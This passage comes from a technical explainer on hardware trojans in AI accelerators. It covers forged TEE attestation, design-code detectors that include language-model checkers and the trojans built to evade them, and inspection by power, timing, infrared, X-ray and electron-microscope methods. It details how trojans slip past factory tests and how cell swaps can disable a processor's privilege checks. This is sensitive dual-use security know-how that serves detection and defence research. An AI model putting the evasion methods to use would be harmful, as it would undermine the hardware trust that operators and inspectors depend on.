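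The processor encrypts everything it sends to the server's memory modules. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the mainboard and a memory module and records this encrypted traffic. The same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes, so the team could build a dictionary of these repetitions. They used it to work out a secret key while an Intel processor was signing with it.

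That key belonged to a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and trustworthy. With it, the team could sign any report, from any computer. Experts had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack would cost about $170,000, but the team spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts.

They took a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and passed it off as their own, without extracting a key from the GPU. Combined with the forged Intel report, this let them run AI software with no protection while the customer's checks still passed. The GPU's signature was real, but the customer could not reliably tell which machine the GPU was in.

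Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update can't replace the processor's encryption, which would be the obvious remedy. Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) classify physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Some services that depend on TEEs have instead begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list.

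The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own well-guarded data centre. The attacker has to open the server, fit the device and control the operating system, and someone with that much access has many other ways to attack. The position is much less reassuring for a customer who rents GPUs from a firm they don't trust, or for two governments that want to inspect each other's data centres. They need attestation most because they can't secure the hardware themselves.

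### Searching the design code

Attestation can't reveal a hidden circuit. Inspecting the chip's design code might, but only people who have the code can do this, mainly the design firm and its suppliers. *COVERT* (2026) points out that a company that buys a finished processor normally gets only documentation.

Older methods look for parts of a design that hardly ever do anything, because a good trigger circuit stays off during ordinary tests. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an encryption circuit that leaks its key when it receives one particular 128-bit message. Random tests would almost never include that message, but they can show that the trigger circuit is unusually inactive. Even one small part of it, with only six inputs, never switched in 20,000 random tests. Hu and colleagues use software to list such inactive parts, then use a mathematical prover to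 check whether each one can ever switch. If it can, the prover finds the input that makes it switch, which is the trigger.

A survey of the field shows that searches for inactive logic can miss a trigger split over several signals, because each signal switches normally and only the combination is rare. These searches can also raise many false alarms. Engineers can instead use a prover to confirm that a design follows a rule, such as "the key never reaches an output", but they have to think of the rule first, and a rule about leaks won't catch a trojan that shuts the chip down.

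Language models offer a quicker way to read the code. In 2025, researchers at the University of Missouri presented PEARL, which prompts a general-purpose language model to check Verilog design code for trojans, sometimes with a few solved examples. The model's output includes an explanation of its verdict, and the method doesn't need a golden reference. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, with 97% accuracy, and the open model DeepSeek-V2 reached about 91%, according to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. Those models are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better on the same test.

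The quality of the test is a bigger problem than that of the models. PEARL's examples came from public collections, including Trust-Hub, the standard collection of sample trojans. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, examined 83 Trust-Hub designs and found that only three were effective trojans. In many of the others, the malicious function worked in simulation but disappeared when software turned the code into a circuit. Some had triggers that apparently nothing could activate.

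Others were very easy to spot. One infected encryption design has five files that the clean version lacks, including one named "Trojan_Trigger". It also has an extra output, which the customer would have to connect before the trojan could leak anything. A real attacker would not label the backdoor, but if researchers leave such clues in, a language model can score well by reading the names.

*TrojanWhisper* (2024) tested how much the wording of code affects language models' ability to detect trojans. On the original designs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found every trojan with no false alarms. After the researchers altered the code, Gemini still found them all without false alarms, but GPT-4o found only 85.7%. Llama 3.1 found the same share, and a third of its alarms were false. These figures may rest on very few trojans, since 85.7% is six out of seven. The models were much better at locating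 the trigger than the payload, for which they identified less than half of the relevant lines.

An attacker who can test a trojan against the detector is even more likely to evade it. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created new trojans to probe the weaknesses of detectors based on neural networks, and up to 68.75% of them escaped detection. On the hardest examples, an existing detector found none and the team's improved version found 60%. We should therefore not read PEARL's 97% as the chance of catching a competent attacker, who would keep revising the trojan until the available detectors missed it.

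### Why most alarms would be false

Even if a detector were 97% reliable, most of its alarms would be wrong. Suppose it flags 97% of modules that contain a trojan (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of clean ones (its specificity). Using 97% for both is an assumption, because TechRadar's article gives only an overall accuracy for PEARL. Suppose one module in 10,000 contains a trojan. Nobody knows the real rate, but one in 10,000 is probably a high guess, because Krieg could find no report of a real hardware trojan attack.

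A check of a million modules would then give these results on average:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a trojan | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 29,997 | 969,903 | 999,900 |
| Total | 30,094 | 969,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 30,094 alarms, 97 (about 0.3%) are real. If an engineer needed an hour to investigate each alarm, the false ones would take about 15 years of full-time work. The detector would still be useful, since it narrows the search from a million modules to about 30,000. But an alarm alone is very weak evidence that a module is malicious, and a news report that an AI had "found a backdoor" in a chip would need much stronger evidence.

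For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean module in 10,000 (a specificity of 99.99%). Another option is to run a second detector on the flagged modules. If it were equally reliable and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 9.5% of the modules flagged by both would contain trojans. A third such detector would raise this to 77%, but the three would miss about nine trojans in 100. In practice their mistakes would be related. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) notes that most machine-learning detectors learn from the same Trust-Hub collection, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

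Tests that set off the trojan avoid this problem because, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out, they never produce a false alarm. If a module leaks its key when it receives a certain message, the only open question is whether somebody did it on purpose. This is a strong reason to prefer methods like that of Hu and colleagues, which try to recover the trigger, over a language model's assessment of the code. A language model could still suggest where to look.

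### A clean design and an altered chip

TechRadar describes trojans as alterations that attackers insert "during chip manufacturing", but PEARL examines the design code, which engineers finish before manufacturing starts, so it can't detect later changes. A2, the re-doped transistors of Becker and colleagues, and the cell swap of Dorschel and colleagues all leave the design code clean, so even a perfect detector would classify it as clean.

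Chips have the same problem that Thompson identified in compilers. The design code corresponds to the source code, the chip to the finished program, and the design software and foundry together to the compiler. Engineers can check some of the steps in between. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), for example, searches the netlist that software generates from the design code. Design firms can also compare the final layout with the netlist before sending the layout to the foundry. After that, no check on the design firm's computers can show whether the foundry changed the design.

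Wheeler considered whether his double-compiling method could work for chips. One obstacle is legal, because suppliers of ready-made blocks often forbid chip designers and manufacturers from seeing inside them. The technical obstacle is that a computer can quickly check whether two programs match byte for byte, but no equally simple test shows that a piece of silicon matches its design.

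## Testing and imaging a chip without destroying it

Manufacturers test every chip before selling it, because some always have manufacturing defects. These tests are designed to catch accidental defects, and a trojan's designer can plan around them. A buyer who suspects a trojan can also search for its trigger, measure the chip's power draw and timing, or image its circuits with infrared light or X-rays, all without destroying the chip.

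### Factory tests and the odds of finding a trigger

A typical defect is a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Before production, software uses the netlist to find inputs that would give a wrong output if a particular wire were stuck. A test machine then feeds these inputs into every finished chip through the scan chains. Dubrova and colleagues note that the software works from the original netlist and usually assumes one kind of defect. The tests could therefore cover nearly all the wires in the design but none of the trojan's, which aren't in that netlist.

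A tester might still set off a trojan by chance, but the odds depend heavily on how many wires the trigger checks. If it compares 64 wires with one fixed number, setting it off takes 2^64 random tries on average, or about 585 years at a billion tries per second. A week of testing at that rate would have about one chance in 30,000 of succeeding.

| Width of the trigger | Possible values | Average search at a billion random tries per second |
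|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years |

These times are for a single chip. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip in the production run contains it, so a company with 10,000 accelerators could divide up the search and expect to find a 64-bit trigger in about three weeks. An attacker can easily prevent this by using a longer trigger, because each extra bit doubles the search and needs only a few more transistors. A 128-bit trigger would take too long to guess with any practical number of accelerators.

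The tester also has to get the value onto the right wires and notice when the payload acts. For example, a trojan that leaks a key through its power draw can leave every output correct.

Testers can improve their odds of activating a trigger that depends on rare events inside the chip. They simulate the design with random inputs, list the internal wires that seldom carry a 1, and construct inputs that set those wires to 1 more often. Suppose a trigger needs eight such wires to be 1 at the same moment, and each is 1 in only one random test out of 100. If the wires are independent, all eight are 1 together once in 100^8 tests on average, which takes almost four months at a billion tests per second. If the constructed inputs set each wire to 1 a quarter of the time, this happens once in 4^8 = 65,536 tests, which takes less than a thousandth of a second.

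Wires in a real chip are rarely independent, and a large chip has far more combinations of rare wires than anyone could test. Targeted inputs don't help against the 64-bit comparison, because its wires carry ordinary data and each is 1 about half the time. The only rare signal is inside the trojan, which the tester's software can't examine.

A trigger spread over time is harder to find by any of these methods. If it needs four particular values in a row, a tester who resets the chip after each input will never activate it. The image counter that Ahmed and colleagues hid in an accelerator evaded the accelerator's compiler checks for this reason. A 52-bit counter that advances with every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock would activate after 26 days, far longer than a factory test lasts. Such a counter normally resets when the chip loses power, so the attacker has to choose a number that the chip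 will reach between restarts.

Mathematical provers cover all inputs at once, but they check the design rather than the finished chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) also explains that a prover can follow a circuit with memory for only a limited number of clock cycles, so it misses a trigger that takes longer.

### Chips that test themselves

Many chips also test themselves, often every time they start. Storing a full set of test inputs for a large design could take several gigabits, so the chip generates a fixed series of random-looking inputs. It then condenses the outputs into a short checksum. Becker and colleagues' rigged random number generator would pass such a test because its designer can choose frozen values that give the expected checksum.

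Dubrova and colleagues estimate that finding such values takes an average of 2^(*n*−1) simulations for an *n*-bit checksum. This is feasible for the usual 32 bits, but a 64-bit checksum would require about 9 × 10^18 simulations. One computer running a million simulations per second would need nearly 300,000 years.

A longer checksum wouldn't detect a dormant trojan. The test's fixed inputs are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the circuit gives the right outputs and checksum. A foundry could also alter the self-test circuit so that it always reports success. Passing the test is good evidence that the tested circuits have no accidental defects, but very little evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip.

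### Triggers that ordinary inputs never contain

A tester who tries only valid inputs can miss a trojan's trigger, however long the test lasts. In May 2026, North Dakota State University announced three trojans that can evade such tests, designed by its researchers and colleagues at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, and a method for detecting them (NDSU, 2026).

The trojans are designed for clockless chips. An ordinary chip uses a clock to determine when each value is ready. The clockless circuits in the study, called Pre-Charge Half Buffer circuits, instead use two wires for each bit. A 1 on only the first wire means the bit is 0, and a 1 on only the second means it is 1. When both wires carry 0, the value hasn't arrived yet. The two wires should never both carry 1.

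Illegal combinations are a convenient trigger because normal data never contains them. The NDSU trojans add almost no circuitry and stay dormant until an attacker sends a crafted abnormal input. They can then leak secrets such as encryption keys.

To counter this, the team used mathematical proof methods that account for illegal inputs. The methods found every trojan in 28 designs, including encryption circuits of up to 2,048 bits. *Illegal Trojan design and detection in asynchronous NULL Convention Logic*, an earlier study of two related types of clockless circuit, also reported a 100% detection rate on 50 decryption circuits.

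The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers were looking for a type of trojan they had invented. The method also checks the design before manufacture, so it would miss a trojan added at the foundry. NDSU plans to extend it to more complex circuits with memory, which would be necessary to detect triggers that build up over time.

AI accelerators from Nvidia and its competitors run on clocks, so these trojans don't threaten them. But clocked chips also have forbidden inputs, such as undefined commands, and testers looking for backdoors should try those too.

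### Measuring power and timing

A trojan leaves physical traces even when it is dormant. Its transistors leak a little current, parts of the trigger circuit react to the wires they monitor, and the connections to those wires slow the signals slightly. In 2007, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute proposed finding trojans by looking for these traces, a method called side-channel fingerprinting.

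The tester picks a few chips from a batch and records their power draw while they process a set of inputs. Someone then takes these chips apart to confirm that they are clean. The recordings become the fingerprint, or golden reference, and the tester compares the power draw of all the other chips with it.

Clean chips also differ from one another, because a factory can't make every transistor exactly the same size. Repeating a measurement averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips, which stay the same each time. If the total power draw of clean chips varies by 5% and the trojan adds 0.01%, comparing total power draw can't reveal the trojan.

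But the normal differences between chips follow patterns. A chip with slightly leaky transistors draws more power all the time, so its power recording is higher than the others but has a similar shape. Agrawal and colleagues worked out the main patterns from the clean chips, removed them from a suspect chip's recording, and examined what was left. A trojan that draws power only at certain moments leaves an unusually shaped remainder.

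The team tested this in simulations of an encryption circuit, with trojans that took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of its area. The method revealed trojans that a simple comparison of power draw missed. Dubrova and colleagues write that the approach typically misses a trojan when the circuit around it is more than 1,000 to 10,000 times its size.

One part in 10,000 is a handful of gates in a small encryption circuit but 33.6 million transistors on a chip like Nvidia's Rubin. The 64-bit comparison circuit would need fewer than a thousand transistors. A2, the trojan triggered by a capacitor, took up one part in 160,000 of a very simple processor. These comparisons are rough because power draw depends on activity as well as size, but the gap is very large. Reda and co-authors also say that large chips and manufacturing variation have made such tests less sensitive to small trojans.

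Testers can make a trojan easier to detect by measuring the power draw of one region of the chip at a time. Neighbouring regions tend to vary in the same way, so the ratio between their power draws is steadier than either measurement alone. GPUs seem well suited to this because they contain many copies of the same units, which should all behave alike. But the comparison would not reveal a trojan that an attacker had put into every copy.

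Timing measurements have a similar problem. A trojan connected to a wire delays the wire's signal even if the trigger never occurs, so these measurements, unlike some other tests, don't need the trojan to act. But the delay may be tiny, and the same wire's delay also normally varies from chip to chip.

The trojans that researchers have built for AI accelerators are often large enough that these methods might detect them. But Ahmed and colleagues reported that theirs changed the power draw by at most 9 milliwatts on designs that use 1.6 and 2.1 watts, or about half a percent, and concluded that it would be difficult to detect by profiling power. Help Net Security says the same of HAMLOCK, the backdoor split between a model and a chip, writing that a tester who compared a tainted chip with a clean one "would see noise".

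Both judgements may be too pessimistic. HAMLOCK raised power draw by up to 3.4% in the smallest accelerator, and Agrawal and colleagues could detect much smaller trojans in simulation. In the two larger accelerators, HAMLOCK added no more than 0.05%, which would be much harder to detect. Neither team reports trying fingerprinting, so the question is still open.

Even when fingerprinting works, it only shows that a chip is unusual. The tester can't tell from the fingerprint whether the cause is a trojan or a harmless defect, or what any extra circuit does.

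### Doing without a clean chip

Buyers of AI accelerators will rarely have a golden reference. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip in the batch contains it, and a fingerprint made from those chips includes the trojan's power draw in its baseline. Taking a few chips apart solves this problem only if the inspection can find the trojan, and an inspection that good already shows whether the whole production run is compromised. Fingerprinting is therefore most useful when someone has tampered with only some of the chips or replaced some with counterfeits.

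Several methods try to avoid the need for a reference. One measures many chips and sorts them into groups that behave alike. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) points out that this requires at least one clean chip in the set, because if every chip contains the trojan, there is only one group.

Another approach is to sort many recordings from the same chip into groups. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) turns each recording of a chip's electromagnetic emissions into a picture of how its frequencies change over time. A neural network extracts features from these pictures, and a statistical model determines whether the recordings form one group or two. A second group suggests that something on the chip sometimes behaves differently. Presumably the trojan has to activate during some of the recordings, so the problem of finding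 its trigger remains.

Machine learning can also help a tester judge a recording without a trusted chip. *Robust hardware trojan detection leveraging dual domain features* (2026) combined several detectors and scored 0.987 on a collection of trojans in encryption circuits. A score of 1 means the detector always ranks infected samples above clean ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This is a good result for known trojans in a small circuit, but an encryption circuit is a tiny part of a GPU.

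Testers can use radio waves to look for a dormant trojan. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) transmitted a signal towards a chip and analysed the reflection. The chip's electrical properties change as its transistors switch, which alters the reflection. A trojan's connections also alter the reflection slightly. Krachenfels and colleagues object that the method has too little resolution to detect small changes, and can detect dormant trojans reliably only with a high rate of false alarms.

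### Infrared light through the back of the chip

All the methods described so far measure a large part of the chip at once, so signals from millions of other circuits obscure the signal from a small trojan. Imaging avoids this by measuring each spot separately.

Layers of metal wiring hide a chip's transistors from the front. But silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a microscope using that light can image the transistors from behind. Most modern processors are mounted face down in their packages, an arrangement called flip-chip, so removing the cooler and any metal lid exposes the back.

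The simplest method is to photograph the chip. In 2023, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang showed that a suitable lamp and a digital camera with its infrared filter removed are enough to photograph some chips while they are still on the circuit board. Such a picture can reveal a substituted chip or a large block that isn't in the layout, but not individual gates, because light with a wavelength of about one micrometre blurs anything much smaller. One square micrometre of Nvidia's H100 holds about 100 transistors on average.

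Infrared cameras can also record what the chip emits. One approach maps the heat to calculate how much power each part of the chip consumes, so a tester can locate a suspicious extra load. Another records the faint light that transistors give off and compares it with the layout or a clean chip. A dormant trojan produces little heat or light.

### Making dormant circuits visible with a laser

Krachenfels and colleagues found a way to make a dormant circuit show up as clearly as an active one. They used laser logic state imaging, a chip-industry technique for finding faults.

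A laser scans the back of the chip, and a detector measures the reflected light. The strength of the reflection depends slightly on the electric charge in the silicon, and therefore on whether a transistor is on or off. This effect is too small to see in a circuit that isn't changing. The researchers stop the chip's clock, which holds each transistor in its current state, and make the supply voltage rise and fall about 80,000 times per second. The reflections then flicker at the same rate, and transistors that are on flicker differently from those that are off. A filter that passes only this frequency produces an image of the frozen circuit. The method can image a trojan that has never been triggered because the supply voltage reaches every transistor.

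The team tested three FPGAs, a 28-nanometre and a 20-nanometre one from Xilinx and a 28-nanometre one from Microchip. FPGAs suit such experiments because a researcher can add a trojan by loading a new configuration. The team photographed a clean design, changed it, photographed it again with the clock stopped at the same point, and subtracted one image from the other.

On all three chips, the images showed small changes to the configuration of a single logic block. On the 28-nanometre Xilinx chip, the team also detected a rerouted signal and two trojans from a public collection, one that added six logic gates and another that included a small counter. Two images of the same clean design showed no clear differences, so noise can't explain the results.

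To prepare the chips, the researchers removed the larger capacitors from the circuit boards, because capacitors smooth out the voltage changes the method depends on. They also cooled the Microchip device in a household freezer and prised off its lid with a knife. The chips still worked afterwards, but few data-centre operators would want to do this to an expensive GPU.

The laser spot was about one micrometre wide. The method can detect changes smaller than the spot because the laser moves in steps of a few nanometres, and the overlapping measurements differ slightly. A lens that touches the silicon narrows the spot to about 250 nanometres, which Krachenfels and colleagues consider enough to distinguish individual transistors in a 14-nanometre process. Intel had used the same method to image single inverters on a 14-nanometre test chip. On an H100, a square 250 nanometres wide still contains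 about six transistors on average.

Scanning an entire GPU would also take a long time. The fastest scans in the study spent 2.1 milliseconds on each pixel. At that speed, a die of 800 square millimetres would take almost three weeks with one pixel per square micrometre, and about ten months with pixels of 250 nanometres. A tester could do this for a few suspicious chips or a few critical circuits, but not for every chip in a data centre.

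Krachenfels and colleagues conclude that no malicious change to an FPGA's configuration "stays undetected", which is a strong claim to base on three chips and a few changes. It is also unclear how well the method works on chips with fixed circuits, such as GPUs. They argue that it should reveal the capacitor of a trojan like A2, and perhaps altered doping, because both affect the reflected light, but they had no such chip to test. They also acknowledge that the laser may miss a change to only the metal wiring.

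The owner of an FPGA can make a clean image by loading a trusted configuration, but the owner of a GPU can't. For fixed chips, the researchers suggest comparing the image with the layout file, which would remove the need for a clean chip. Nvidia could do this, but its customers don't have the layout.

Newer manufacturing processes will make infrared methods harder to use. Intel's 18A process, for example, supplies power through metal on the back of the chip, which blocks the view of the transistors. Stacked chips such as HBM pose a similar problem because the upper dies cover the lower ones.

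### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through metal as well as silicon, so they can show the wiring that infrared light misses. Their much shorter wavelength also allows finer detail. The most detailed method is ptychography, which uses no lens to form the image. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector behind the sample records how the X-rays scatter at each position. Because the positions overlap, a computer can work out the one image that fits all the recordings. Researchers repeat this from many angles and combine the results into a three-dimensional model.

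The best published resolution appears to be 4 nanometres, which a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported in *Nature* in 2024. They imaged part of a commercial chip made in a 7-nanometre process and could see the shapes of individual transistors as well as the wires. In principle, a tester could trace every connection in such an image and compare it with the layout. This should reveal added gates and changed wires whether or not the trojan is active. Altered doping would probably remain invisible because doping replaces so few of the silicon atoms.

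Ptychography needs an extremely bright and orderly X-ray beam, which in practice comes from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator the size of a large building. Few synchrotrons exist, and researchers must apply for time on them. A foundry or chip designer could probably arrange access, but ptychography isn't a routine test for a buyer.

The method can also damage or destroy the chip, despite its reputation for being gentle. For the finest resolution, researchers cut out a piece only a few micrometres across, which destroys the chip even though the piece survives. A variant that tilts the chip in the beam can examine a chosen spot without cutting it out. It reached a resolution of about 19 nanometres in 2019, but researchers had first ground the chip thin. Strong X-rays can also damage transistors, so a chip might not work properly afterwards.

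Speed is the biggest obstacle. The Swiss team's system recorded about 14,000 resolution elements, the smallest distinguishable volumes, per second. If each is a cube 4 nanometres on a side, a die of 800 square millimetres with five micrometres of circuitry and wiring contains about 6 × 10^16 of them. Recording them all at that rate would take about 140,000 years. With 20-nanometre cubes and the same rate, it would still take over a thousand years. X-rays are therefore useful mainly when another test has identified a suspicious spot.

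## Taking chips apart under an electron microscope: what delayering reveals and what it misses

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) shows much finer detail than infrared imaging, and unlike a synchrotron, it fits in an ordinary laboratory. However, its electrons barely penetrate the surface of a chip, so an inspector has to remove everything that covers the layer they want to see. Removing and photographing the layers one by one, which is called delayering, destroys the chip, but it lets the inspector find a dormant trojan without knowing its trigger.

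### From the package to a picture of every cell

The inspector first removes the silicon from its package. In the university lecture *IC Reverse Engineering*, Asadi (2021) lists sulphuric acid, nitric acid and mixtures of the two for this job. A milling machine also works.

The analyst next chooses which side of the chip to start from. Reaching the transistors from the front requires removing every wiring layer, but from the back only plain silicon is in the way, so the cells come into view first.

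To get through that silicon, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods ground down the back of a chip until about 20 micrometres were left (*Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy*, 2016). They dissolved the rest in a chemical that etches silicon about 5,000 times faster than silicon oxide, so the etching almost stops at the oxide under the transistors. This took half a day per chip, after several days of finding the right settings.

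Newer chips have much thinner layers, which are easy to grind or etch through by accident. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, thin the silicon to under 5 micrometres and remove the rest with a gas. They then wear away the layers from the back with a beam of argon ions, monitoring the ultraviolet light the surface gives off to know when to stop. The gas also removes the transistors and leaves only the insulation around them, so anyone who wants to examine the transistors' silicon has to do it before the gas is applied.

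At each layer, the SEM sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface. The beam knocks other electrons out of the material, and a detector counts them at every point. Each count sets the brightness of one pixel.

A single picture covers a tiny area, so even a small chip needs thousands of them. Software joins the overlapping pictures into one image and lays it over the layout file, which gives the type and position of every cell. Pictures taken from the back are mirror images, and small errors in joining them add up, which makes the alignment harder. In one experiment, the joined image was slightly trapezoidal, so the researchers had to correct its perspective before the cells lined up.

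The software can then crop each cell from the image and check it against the layout. Working cells contain vias, the vertical connections to the wiring, so vias where the layout shows a filler cell suggest that someone has added a circuit. To find replaced cells, the software compares each cell with a reference image of the type that should be there.

### Forty planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested how well delayering and electron-microscope imaging work on four chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. One team member had designed the chips earlier, so the researchers had both the chips and their layout files.

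The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so a "red team" altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. To simulate an added cell, the altered file showed filler where the chip had a working cell. A "blue team" then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Comparing a clean chip with an altered file is a fair substitute for comparing an altered chip with a clean file, because the software only checks for mismatches.

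The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, adding four cells and replacing six. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
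| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three that it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dirt caused many of these false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

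Only about 7% of the alarms were real, but the false ones take much less work to rule out than false alarms from a program that reads design code, because a person can compare two pictures and often see at once that a speck of dirt caused the alarm. One of the researchers told COMPAMED, a medical-technology trade fair, that the team could sort out the false alarms quickly by hand.

The perfect score on added cells is the most useful result for defenders, because many trojans that researchers have built need extra components in the gaps of a layout. For example, A2 and the power-leaking trojan of Perez and Pagliarini should both show up in the images in place of filler.

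The team photographed only the bottom of each chip, where the cells are, so it could miss changes to the wiring. For example, the attack that makes an accelerator's multipliers wear out early swaps the input wires of adders without changing the adders, so a picture of the cells could look normal. Finding this attack would also require pictures of the wiring layers.

### Opposite gates that look the same

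The failures at 28 nanometres may have occurred because the images weren't sharp enough, in which case a better microscope would help, or because some cells really look the same. Dorschel and colleagues used the published images to find out which.

They reduced each type of cell to the pattern of its vias. To remove noise, they lined up 50 examples of the same type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions, and gave each pair a similarity score:

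similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in the two patterns, counting each match once

If two patterns contain 16 different vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The average score was 0.5 at 28 nanometres and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older processes. Five pairs at 28 nanometres scored 1, meaning they were identical. Four of these paired an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they match. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one identical pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although its closest pairs scored 0.97.

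So sharper images of the vias would not help with these pairs. Dorschel and colleagues also expect little benefit from imaging the lowest wiring layer, where XOR and XNOR gates differ little or not at all.

The three changes that the blue team missed were not of this kind. When Dorschel and colleagues applied their own method to the same images, it found all 24 replaced cells, including those three. False alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometres fell from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software wrongly classified bright specks as vias. The researchers therefore recommend using both methods together.

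This perfect score would not hold against a competent attacker, because the red team chose its cells at random. The nine cell types in the five identical pairs account for only about 9,600 of the 28-nanometre chip's 1.47 million cells, so a random swap is unlikely to involve one of them, but an attacker would look for those cells.

### Two swapped cells in a processor

Dorschel and colleagues showed what such an attacker could do to Ibex, an open-source processor core. They produced complete layouts in the 65- and 28-nanometre processes, then swapped three XNOR and XOR gates in the 65-nanometre layout and two inverters and buffers in the 28-nanometre one. Either change makes the privilege-checking circuit approve every request, so any program could read keys and passwords from protected memory or bypass the firmware checks. The swaps require no new wires because the replacement cells connect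 in the same places.

The researchers tested the layouts in simulation and never had the altered chips made. They could still judge what the chips would look like because the published images include nearly all the cell types involved.

The argument is stronger for the 28-nanometre version. At 65 nanometres no pair is identical, and the new method missed about half of the swaps in two of the hardest pairs. If it missed each of three swaps half of the time, independently, it would miss all three only about one time in eight. But the inspectors would still have to find the detected swaps among thousands of false alarms.

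Both versions also have the obvious weakness of lacking a trigger. Any program that tried to read protected memory would succeed, so a simple test of the memory protection would expose the backdoor. Dorschel and colleagues say a dormant version would need many more swaps. Nobody has shown that an attacker could build a good trigger entirely from cells that look like their neighbours' opposites, which is much harder than reversing two signals.

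Design software can remedy this by avoiding all nine cell types and building the same functions from others. Doing so for the 28-nanometre design increased the area by only 0.013%, the power use by 0.022% and the delay by 0.047%. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would not resemble any cell that belongs in the layout. Foundries could also design their libraries so that no two cells share a via pattern.

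Only the design firm or the foundry can take these steps, and only before manufacture, because the choice of cells can't be changed in a finished chip.

It is unclear how many identical pairs the cell libraries of current AI chips contain. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem gets worse as features shrink, but they examined only one library per process, and the trend rests mainly on the 28-nanometre library. They mention another team's study of a 55-nanometre library, which found many similar patterns but no identical ones. Nvidia or TSMC could count the identical pairs in their own chips' libraries without a microscope, since they have the drawings of the cells.

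### How long a GPU would take

The chips in these studies were tiny compared with AI chips. Each of the two dies in a Rubin GPU measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). That is more than 800 times the area that Puschner and colleagues examined at 28 nanometres.

With pixels 5 nanometres wide, one layer of such a die requires

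800 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 3.2 × 10^13 pixels

A microscope that records 20 million pixels per second would need about 18.5 days to image one layer of one die, not counting the time for moving the sample, refocusing and overlapping the pictures. At the pace of the 28-nanometre experiment, the same layer would take more than three years.

Microscopes with many beams are faster. ZEISS sells one with 91 beams and says it covers a square millimetre in less than two minutes with 4-nanometre pixels. *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes an even faster version, which recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a delayered graphics processor in 0.6 seconds.

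| Microscope | Pixel width | One layer of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| One beam, 20 million pixels per second | 5 nm | 18.5 days |
| 91 beams, at the maker's stated speed | 4 nm | Under 27 hours |
| 331 beams, if it kept up its speed in the test | 5 nm | About 3 hours |

These are manufacturers' figures, and the last one ignores the pauses between pictures. Even so, a laboratory with the right equipment can apparently photograph the cells of a whole GPU in days. The wiring takes longer. If a die has 15 wiring layers, the 91-beam microscope would need about 17 days to photograph them all, plus the time to remove each layer evenly across the die.

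The pixels might also be too coarse. Five-nanometre pixels are probably fine enough for vias on a 28-nanometre chip, but Rubin is made on a 3-nanometre process. Halving the width of the pixels quadruples their number, so the single beam would need 74 days per layer instead of 18.5.

Someone also has to check the false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues had about one false alarm per 16,000 cells when looking for replaced cells at 28 nanometres. At that rate, the software would raise about 620,000 false alarms on a large die with 10 billion standard cells. At ten seconds each, checking them would take one person most of a working year. A company like Nvidia could afford this for a chip that it sells by the million, but a university group would find it hard to justify.

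### Making the doping visible

The cell matching described so far compares vias and outlines. Becker and colleagues' random-number trojan changes only the doping, so finding it requires a different kind of image.

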